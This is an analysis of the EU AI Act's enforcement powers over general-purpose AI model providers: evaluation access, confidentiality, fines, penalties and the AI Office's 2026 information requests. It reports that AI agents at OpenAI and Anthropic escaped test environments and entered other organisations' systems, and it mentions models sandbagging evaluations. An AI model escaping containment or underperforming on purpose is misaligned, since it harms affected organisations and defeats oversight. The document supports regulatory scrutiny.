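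A single clear example from a black-box test can prove that a model will do something dangerous. Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that it will not, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and the results depend on how skilfully they write them. Casper and colleagues (2024) found such methods unreliable for detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, noting that black-box access becomes more informative if the provider also supplies a version of the model that does not refuse requests or shows the model's written reasoning.

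A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a testing organisation. METR said that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and it had only limited access to the information needed to interpret its results.

Grey-box access can reveal rare behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is. Suppose a model gives a usable recipe for a toxin once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times will probably never see the recipe, but could detect the risk from the probabilities. If users made a million such requests, about 100 would succeed. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further on their own examples. This can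 show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

With white-box access, testers can read and alter the values that the model computes as it runs. For example, they can look for internal signs of deception or put the model into states that prompts would not easily produce. Charnock and colleagues conclude that this level of access allows the most accurate evaluations, and cite research in which attacks on a model's internals exposed dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, since a dishonest tester might reconstruct parts of the model or steal the weights.

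Some evidence lies outside the model, such as source code, training data, logs and internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to this material "outside-the-box" access. The material may matter more to the AI Office than the weights, because a provider breaches Article 55 if it never assessed its model's risks, and only its records can show whether it did. Requests under Article 91 therefore remain useful even after testers have full access to the model.

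Short testing periods also limit what testers find. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum or maximum testing period, so the Commission can give its own experts longer.

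When a provider releases a model's weights openly, as many Chinese laboratories do, the AI Office can download them and have white-box access immediately, without the provider's cooperation. It would still need the provider's help to see the training data, the internal tests or any stronger, unreleased version of the model.

### Keeping the material secret

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Article 78(2) allows the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete the data when they no longer need it. The Implementing Regulation applies Article 78(2) to outside experts. It also binds them to Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires officials to keep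 professional secrets even after they leave their posts.

Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may set a deadline for a provider to mark its business secrets, explain each claim and supply a redacted copy. If the provider does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose information despite a valid claim if there is an overriding interest, but it must first give the provider a week to object.

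A provider facing a fine has a right to defend itself, so a limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's full, unredacted file under strict conditions. That file might include a competitor's documents. CCIA Europe wanted tighter limits on this access. The final regulation allows the Commission to withhold or redact a document in exceptional circumstances, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the provider's need for it in its defence.

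These rules offer little protection against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, and nobody can take the copy back, whereas a memo loses some of its value with time. BSA cited a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. The weights are safest if they stay where they are, because a second copy in Brussels would give thieves another target.

### Testing on the provider's own servers

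Testing can take place on the provider's servers. Article 2 allows the Commission to ask for access to weights but does not require the provider to send a copy, and the other kinds of access can be given remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Testers could also travel to the developer's offices. Remote testing could avoid a dispute over whether US or Chinese export rules allow the weights to leave the country, and BSA's comments suggest that large developers would accept it much more readily than sending a copy.

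The AI Office would then have to trust the provider on several points, most importantly that the model under test is the one Europeans use. A company could give the testers a more cautious version with the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model's name does not establish which configuration someone evaluated or which one a service is running.

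The AI Office could buy an ordinary account and compare its answers with those of the test version, but this may not reliably show whether both use the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably detects when a determined company has substituted a different model. Comparing word probabilities worked best, but it requires a trusted reference copy of the model and a service that reveals those probabilities. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing checks can also wrongly flag an honest provider that has only made permitted changes to how it runs the model.

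The provider also controls the filters, the connection and the logs, so an official in Brussels cannot see whether a company in California has stopped recording the test questions. Recorded questions can end up in later training data even if nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

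Special hardware can remove part of this need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software running inside, which the developer and the tester check before sending in the weights and the questions. The chip then runs the test, releases the results that both sides have agreed to, and deletes the rest.

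In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the idea with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. In 2026 Trask and colleagues tried it with a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The test kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the testers.

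An enclave would largely settle the argument about logging for the AI Office, because the provider could keep its security logs without learning anything about the questions. However, Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud operator and the chip maker could still defeat the protection if they worked together. In their trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the chip makers were the only independent safeguard. The AI Office would do better to insist on a cloud company unconnected with the provider.

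The trial also returned only overall scores, far less than white-box access would provide. It used a small model, while the largest models need many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that reliable output from one chip might not tell auditors enough about such systems. An enclave proves only which model ran inside it. To show that European customers get the same model, the provider would need to produce matching fingerprints from the servers that handle those customers' requests.

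### An example: a provider that answers only in part

Suppose a company in Seattle sells access to a closed model with systemic risk. It has no office in the EU, only a hired representative in Brussels. In March the Commission sends the representative a request, with a four-week deadline, for the technical documentation and the full results of the company's tests for cyberattack capabilities.

The company must send a complete and accurate answer by that date. It must send the documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which has special legal status in the EU, so a foreign company may need time to arrange one. It can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. If it doesn't reply, the Commission can fine it, and the AI Office can get whatever documentation the representative holds.

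In April the company sends the documentation and a two-page summary of its tests, but withholds the full results, saying they contain trade secrets. Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, because the confidentiality rules are meant to protect them. The company could argue that the full results are not necessary, but it risks a fine by deciding this for itself, since the Commission can also fine a provider for an incomplete answer. Article 91 does not allow the AI Office to presume that the missing results are bad, but the office can repeat the request, invite the company to a structured dialogue, or conclude that the information is insufficient and prepare an evaluation.

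In May, after the AI Office consults the Board, the Commission orders the company to provide remote access to its model for 20 working days from 15 June. The company must include word probabilities and the version its own staff use, which does not refuse requests. It must not record the questions put to the model. Its directors in Seattle must arrange the access. They can comment on the chosen experts or challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, but a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it.

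On 15 June the experts receive a login to the public version of the model, with the usual filters and a limit of 200 questions a day. This is less access than the decision requires. The AI Office can document the shortfall and demand a correction, and the Commission can fine the company for failing to provide access, but neither can open the rest of the model from Brussels. The experts can use their 200 daily questions and whatever they learn from the documents. If the company cancels the login, they can try to buy an ordinary account.

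## Fines, market restrictions and daily penalties

A provider that limits access to its model, as the Seattle company in the example did, risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that the provider correct its conduct, reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal compliance talks with providers as the first choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough.

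### What the Commission can request under Article 93

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can request that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright, training summaries and representatives. It can also request that the provider take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

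A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* lists these requests among the ways to enforce providers' duties.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users or disabling it. By analogy, a provider that withdrew a model would stop offering it in the EU, and one that recalled it would also cut off existing users, which is hard once people have downloaded the model.

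The Commission's power under Article 93 to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets extra duties for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. If a provider has never carried out the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, the Commission can request that it reduce the risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The provider could prevent that evaluation by refusing access to the model.

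The Commission could still fine the provider for the missing tests or for the refusal. It could also request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, because Article 93 does not require an evaluation for these measures. They are the most drastic measures available but have the fewest express conditions. In practice, a court would expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

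Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. A foreign provider may find this attractive, and the Commission avoids a dispute over evidence held abroad.

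Article 101 does not list the breach of a binding commitment among its grounds for a fine. If a provider broke a commitment, the Commission would need time either to reopen the case and prove an underlying infringement, or to request the promised measure under Article 93 and fine the provider if it still did not comply.

### When the Commission can impose a fine

Article 101(1), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has four grounds:

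- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The same ceiling applies to all four grounds for a fine. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers incorrect information about AI systems. This matters to a foreign provider deciding whether to cooperate, because the fine for refusing to hand over a file can be as large as the fine for the breach the file would reveal.

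The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Large companies with compliance departments will rarely avoid a fine on this ground, but an honest mistake can be a defence. For example, a provider that missed the notification deadline because it underestimated its training compute by 20% could point out that the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also consider commitments made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that these criteria are less detailed than those for AI systems, which makes fines harder to predict. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals could end up owing more.

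### How the ceiling works out

The ceiling is the larger of two amounts, so its weight depends on the size of the company.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Highest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
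| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that, the fixed limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A laboratory that gives its model away and earns nothing could still face a fine of €15 million, although the proportionality requirement should keep the actual amount well below that.

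For large providers, the 3% ceiling on fines is lower than the ceilings under some other EU laws. Christoph compares it with 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the GDPR, and calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

The percentage applies to turnover in "the preceding financial year", but Article 101 does not specify whether that means the year before the infringement or the year before the Commission's decision. Suppose a fast-growing provider earned €5 billion in 2026 and €15 billion in 2027. If it broke the rules in 2027 and the Commission fined it in 2028, the ceiling would be €150 million based on 2026 turnover or €450 million based on 2027 turnover. In competition cases the Commission normally uses the year before its decision, and it will probably do the same here.

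### Whose turnover counts

Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, and Article 3(3) defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" or public body (Future of Life Institute online edition of the Act). Read literally, Article 101 therefore counts only the turnover of the company that places the model on the market, but Freshfields reads it as covering the turnover of the whole corporate group.

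If a laboratory with a turnover of €400 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the ceiling on the fine depends on whose turnover counts. The ceiling is €15 million if only the laboratory's turnover counts, because 3% of that is only €12 million, and €9 billion if the group's turnover counts.

The wording of Article 101 favours the literal reading. Article 99 bases its percentage fines for AI systems on the turnover of an "undertaking", which can include a whole group of companies. Article 101 does not use that word, and courts are reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its text. Freshfields adds the word "group" without explaining why.

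The purpose of the provision supports counting the whole group's turnover. Article 101(3) requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which would be difficult if a group could lower its ceiling by making a small subsidiary the provider. EU competition law has long based fines on group turnover for similar reasons. The Commission will probably use group turnover here too, and a court may well agree, but a provider would have a respectable argument against it. The question matters less if the provider itself earns most of the group's revenue.

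### From preliminary findings to a decision

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets the rules for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can request documents, test a model and request measures before it opens such a case. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond.

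Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The March draft allowed only 14 days, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported. The industry association CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

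The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. It must be in an official EU language, and the provider must translate any supporting documents in other languages. An American company can submit everything in English, while a laboratory in Hangzhou might have three weeks to translate its training records and internal emails from Chinese.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only its outside advisers can read the rest, and they are not allowed to show it to the provider. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore be unable to respond to some of the evidence. The outside advisers have one week to request a version they can share.

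Article 8 also allows a provider to use the documents only in the same case or in related proceedings about the AI Act. A company could not, for example, pass them to a trade agency in Washington to support a complaint about EU regulation.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision. Under Article 6, the Commission can reopen the case if requested measures do not work, if the provider breaks its commitments or has given misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This list is not exhaustive. CCIA Europe objected that providers would face permanent uncertainty and wanted the Commission to reopen cases only if there was significant new evidence.

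### How long the Commission has

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when the conduct ends. A provider that never appoints a required representative therefore cannot avoid a fine by waiting for the period to expire.

Each step the Commission takes in its investigation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. If a provider ends an infringement on 1 March 2027, the Commission's power to fine it would expire in March 2032. A request for documents in February 2032 would extend that to February 2037. Further requests could extend it only to March 2037, plus any time the case spends before the EU courts. CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period rather than restart it, but the Commission kept the restart.

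Article 11 sets a separate five-year period for enforcing a fine. The period begins when the decision becomes final, which normally means that the provider can no longer challenge it. It restarts each time the Commission, or a member state acting at the Commission's request, takes action to enforce payment. It does not run while the provider has been given time to pay or while a court has suspended enforcement.

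Article 11 has no equivalent of the ten-year limit. If a fine became final in 2030 and a member state tried to collect it in 2034, the Commission would have until 2039 to enforce it. Another attempt in 2038 would extend the deadline to 2043. The Commission can keep a fine enforceable indefinitely by trying to collect it at least once every five years, although a court might not count a routine reminder as an attempt.

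These rules don't help the Commission collect from a provider with no assets in the EU, but they mean that such a provider could face an old debt if it opened a European office ten or fifteen years later.

### Powers over chatbots and other AI systems

The European Union gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems when it amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. This includes, for example, a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. But if a German firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, national authorities supervise the tool.

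National authorities generally remain responsible for systems in sensitive sectors. These exceptions include systems connected with products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the underlying model. This would include the Grok chatbot in the social network X.

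The table compares these powers with those over models.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering business premises | No power | Premises in the EU |
| Ordering a company to retain data | No express power | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect information |
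| Smaller companies | The higher amount applies | The lower amount applies |
| Breach of a binding commitment | Not a listed ground for a fine | Fine and daily penalties |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but without rules | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Publication of decisions | No rule | Compulsory |

For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the 7% ceiling is €2.1 billion. A smaller firm can face a lower ceiling under the rules for AI systems than under those for models. For example, a company with a turnover of €100 million that qualifies as a "small mid-cap", the Act's category for firms just above small and medium size, has a ceiling of €3 million for most breaches of the system rules, but could be fined up to €15 million as a model provider.

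During an inspection, officials can enter business premises "located in the Union", examine and copy records in any form, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* likened these powers to those in EU competition law.

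Article 75a also mentions remote inspections, but officials in Brussels could inspect a server in California remotely only if the company connected them to it. The order to retain data is useful in such cases because it can require a company to keep chat logs or test results that it would otherwise delete, and the company can be punished if it deletes them anyway. The AI Office can also charge a non-compliant company the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

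A periodic penalty payment is a sum that grows each day until a company complies. Under Article 75c(5), the AI Office can impose one to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal demand for information, correct a breach or keep its commitments. The daily maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, or about €82 million a day, that is about €4.1 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach €900 million after 219 days, equal to the highest fine the company could face as a model provider under Article 101, and €1.5 billion after a year.

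The limit is worded as 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which could mean 5% of annual turnover for each day. That would be €1.5 billion a day in the same example, and a court is unlikely to accept that reading.

### A second route to the same company

The system-level powers give the Commission a second way to act against a company that runs a chatbot on its own model. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou offers such a chatbot in Europe and has an office in Munich. The AI Office could investigate the model under Articles 91 to 93 and the chatbot under Articles 75a to 75c. Inspectors could enter the Munich office, and the laboratory could face daily penalties if it refused to cooperate.

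If a provider has no office in the EU, inspectors have no premises there to visit. The AI Office could still order the provider to retain its data and could impose daily penalties. But the penalties would only increase the amount owed, which the Commission would, as usual, struggle to collect.

The two sets of powers also enforce different duties. Under Article 75, the AI Office enforces the rules on AI systems, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, these rules have also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Most duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028. A provider that has never assessed its model's systemic risks breaches Article 55, but the AI Office cannot punish that breach with a daily penalty for the chatbot.

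Evidence may be easier to transfer from one case to the other. Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. If inspectors checking the chatbot in Munich found a report of dangerous results from testing the model, the AI Office could probably use it in a case about the model. But the AI Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of each inspection, so a provider could challenge an inspection if its real aim was to search for documents about the model.

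The rule is stricter when officials want to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse. They may do so only if the company agrees, according to Recital 32 of the amending regulation.

A laboratory that only sells other businesses access to its model, or only publishes the model for download, may have no system of its own for the AI Office to investigate. If the AI Office ordered a company to withdraw its chatbot, the model behind it could remain available in other companies' products.

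### Whether model providers can face daily penalties

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments once, in the sentence on fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Implementing Regulation mentions them several times in its rules on limitation periods. Neither specifies when the Commission may impose such a payment on a model provider or how large it may be. Uuk pointed this out in April, noting that Article 76 of the Digital Services Act and Article 31 of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms, do have express rules.

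The Commission probably cannot impose daily penalties on a provider for breaking the rules on models. Article 101(1) authorises "fines", and a penalty needs a clear legal basis. Without a maximum, a provider could not tell what it might owe. The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office detailed powers to impose daily penalties for AI systems but added nothing similar for models. The best argument that the Commission does have this power is weaker. It is that the words about daily penalties in Article 101 would otherwise have no effect, and courts try to give every part of a law some meaning.

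Uuk asked the Commission to use the Implementing Regulation to fill the gap, but the Commission did not. It was probably right not to try, because an implementing regulation can only set out how to apply powers that the Act already grants. Only the European Parliament and the Council can add a new penalty to the Act.

The Commission can impose repeated fines instead. If a provider ignores a request for documents, the Commission can fine it, send another request and fine it again if it still doesn't answer. But before each fine, the Commission must issue new preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply, and a wealthy provider might be willing to pay a single fine to gain time.

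The Commission can enforce deadlines better under the Digital Services Act, which allows periodic penalty payments. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that in July the Commission ordered the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress to submit a plan for complying with that law by 20 October. AliExpress could face these payments if it failed to comply with the decision. The Commission could also set an AI company a deadline for correcting its model's documentation, but it could not impose a penalty that grew with each day of delay.

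### Whether interim measures have a basis in the Act

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. The draft quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* already contained this power, and the Commission kept it despite industry objections.

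CCIA Europe argued that the provision goes beyond the Act and that the Commission should delete it. The association said the Act and the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems. It also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard and that restricting one model could disrupt the many products built on it. Uuk supported the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly. Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to use it after opening proceedings, but the final text does not allow that.

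The legal basis for interim measures under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation looks weak. The Regulation cites only Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act. Article 92(6) concerns evaluations. Article 101(6) allows the Commission to make detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine, but interim measures come before those proceedings. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly provides for interim measures in Article 70.

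Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible. Article 5(3) describes urgency in very similar words, which suggests that its drafters borrowed from Article 18. But Article 18 only determines when a company must be heard, so the power to restrict its product has to come from another provision.

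The most plausible source is Article 93(1)(c), which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model without first completing an evaluation. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission uses that power in an emergency. A recital in the Implementing Regulation lends some support by stating that the Commission can request measures before opening proceedings. Article 94 would then give the provider a hearing, if necessary after the measure takes effect, which would fill the gap CCIA Europe complained about.

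This reading also solves an enforcement problem. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures under the Implementing Regulation. If the Commission relied on Article 5(3) alone, a provider outside the EU could ignore the order and argue that no fine applied. The Commission would be wise to cite Article 93(1)(c) in any urgent decision and explain why it could not wait.

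If the danger comes from the provider's own chatbot, the AI Office could act against the chatbot instead. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority for AI systems, including the power to impose provisional restrictions under Article 79 if a company does not correct a dangerous system in time.

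## What the AI Office has done with its powers since August 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. It had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that entered other organisations' computer systems. Neither case had gone beyond requests for information, although Bloomberg expected formal proceedings within weeks.

In the first year, before the requests, the Office planned to work closely with providers, especially those that adhered to the Code of Practice, EUbusiness reported. In March, an official complained that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the training summary that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission could not yet fine providers for withholding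 information.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU, and has probably seen some of the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, supports the date. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

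News reports differ on who received which questions. Reuters, in a story Dunya News carried as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, and that questions about copyright followed. Euractiv reported that the security questions went only to some developers, including makers of the most advanced models, and that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Both sets had been sent by 26 August. Euractiv's account is more convincing because it draws on an interview with Virkkunen from that week and fits Mätzler's description, in which providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

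| Subject | When sent | Recipients | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and risk | Week of 24 August | Some developers, including makers of the most advanced models; not named | Protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release |
| Copyright and training data | Same week | More than 30 companies; not named | Compliance with copyright rules, missing training summaries |
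| Summer incidents | October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Escapes from test environments, effects in the EU, changes made since |

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how they act on outside safety recommendations. On 9 October, Virkkunen added that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

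The copyright questions are easier to follow up. They went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A missing summary is probably the simplest breach to prove against a company abroad.

Some developers received no security questions because, according to Virkkunen, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. A foreign provider that talks to the Office early may therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a while.

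The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, although it must not give a misleading answer. The Commission has to follow up with a binding decision before it can penalise a company for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which an unanswered request leads to a second one and only then to a fine. Article 101 does not require the second request, so following this sequence would give a reluctant provider more time.

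On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying she was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. The next known step involved two of those companies.

### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

During the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) left their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model entered those of three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents and gave the AI Office documents voluntarily.

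Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office had found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen spoke about requests for information in Dublin the same day. Her speech covered the same topics as the August letters but did not name the companies. The European Commission officially confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, writing that members of the scientific panel had contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October. If Euronews had the timing right, the requests went out within about five days of that meeting.

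The Office asked the two companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment. It also asked whether any of these cases had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The first request is the most useful to the Office, which cannot search an office in San Francisco, because it covers incidents that were never made public. A company that leaves out an incident risks a fine for an incomplete answer, whether or not the incident itself broke the law.

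There is some evidence of gaps in incident reporting. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission had acknowledged it had not received a report from OpenAI on a May incident in which the company's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Euronews article, says members of the scientific panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a security test, but the reports on the October requests mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

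A Commission spokesperson said that officials were "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The spokesperson was responding to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January.

These replies are the best evidence so far that a formal request has some effect on a large American provider. But nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how complete the replies are. Both companies have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers, so their cooperation does not reliably predict how a company with neither would behave.

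Proceedings could end in a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The 7% figure that Reuters reported applies to banned uses of AI systems.

### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

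Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell argued that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that an escape can hardly count as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious, telling Soares that experts have reached no clear consensus, partly because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

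A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the AI Office will not enforce the AI Act while a model is being tested, but can step in if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had also affected customers in the EU.

The text of the Act gives the comparison little support. A provider's duties begin when it makes a model available in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into a company's servers has not been offered to anyone. The rule on real-world testing does not help much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not cover accidental escapes or models.

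The Commission has a better argument, which starts with models already on the market. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55(1)(b) supports this, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The alleged breach would then be the provider's failure to foresee and guard against an escape, and the escape would be evidence of that failure.

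This argument works only if the escaped model counts as one the company had already placed on the EU market. Suppose a company sells a model in Europe and tests a modified version in its own laboratory. If both versions come from the same large training run, the Commission counts them as one model, so the test would have taken place after the model reached the market and Article 2(8) would not protect the company. If the tested version came from a new training run and nobody outside the company had used it, the exemption would probably apply.

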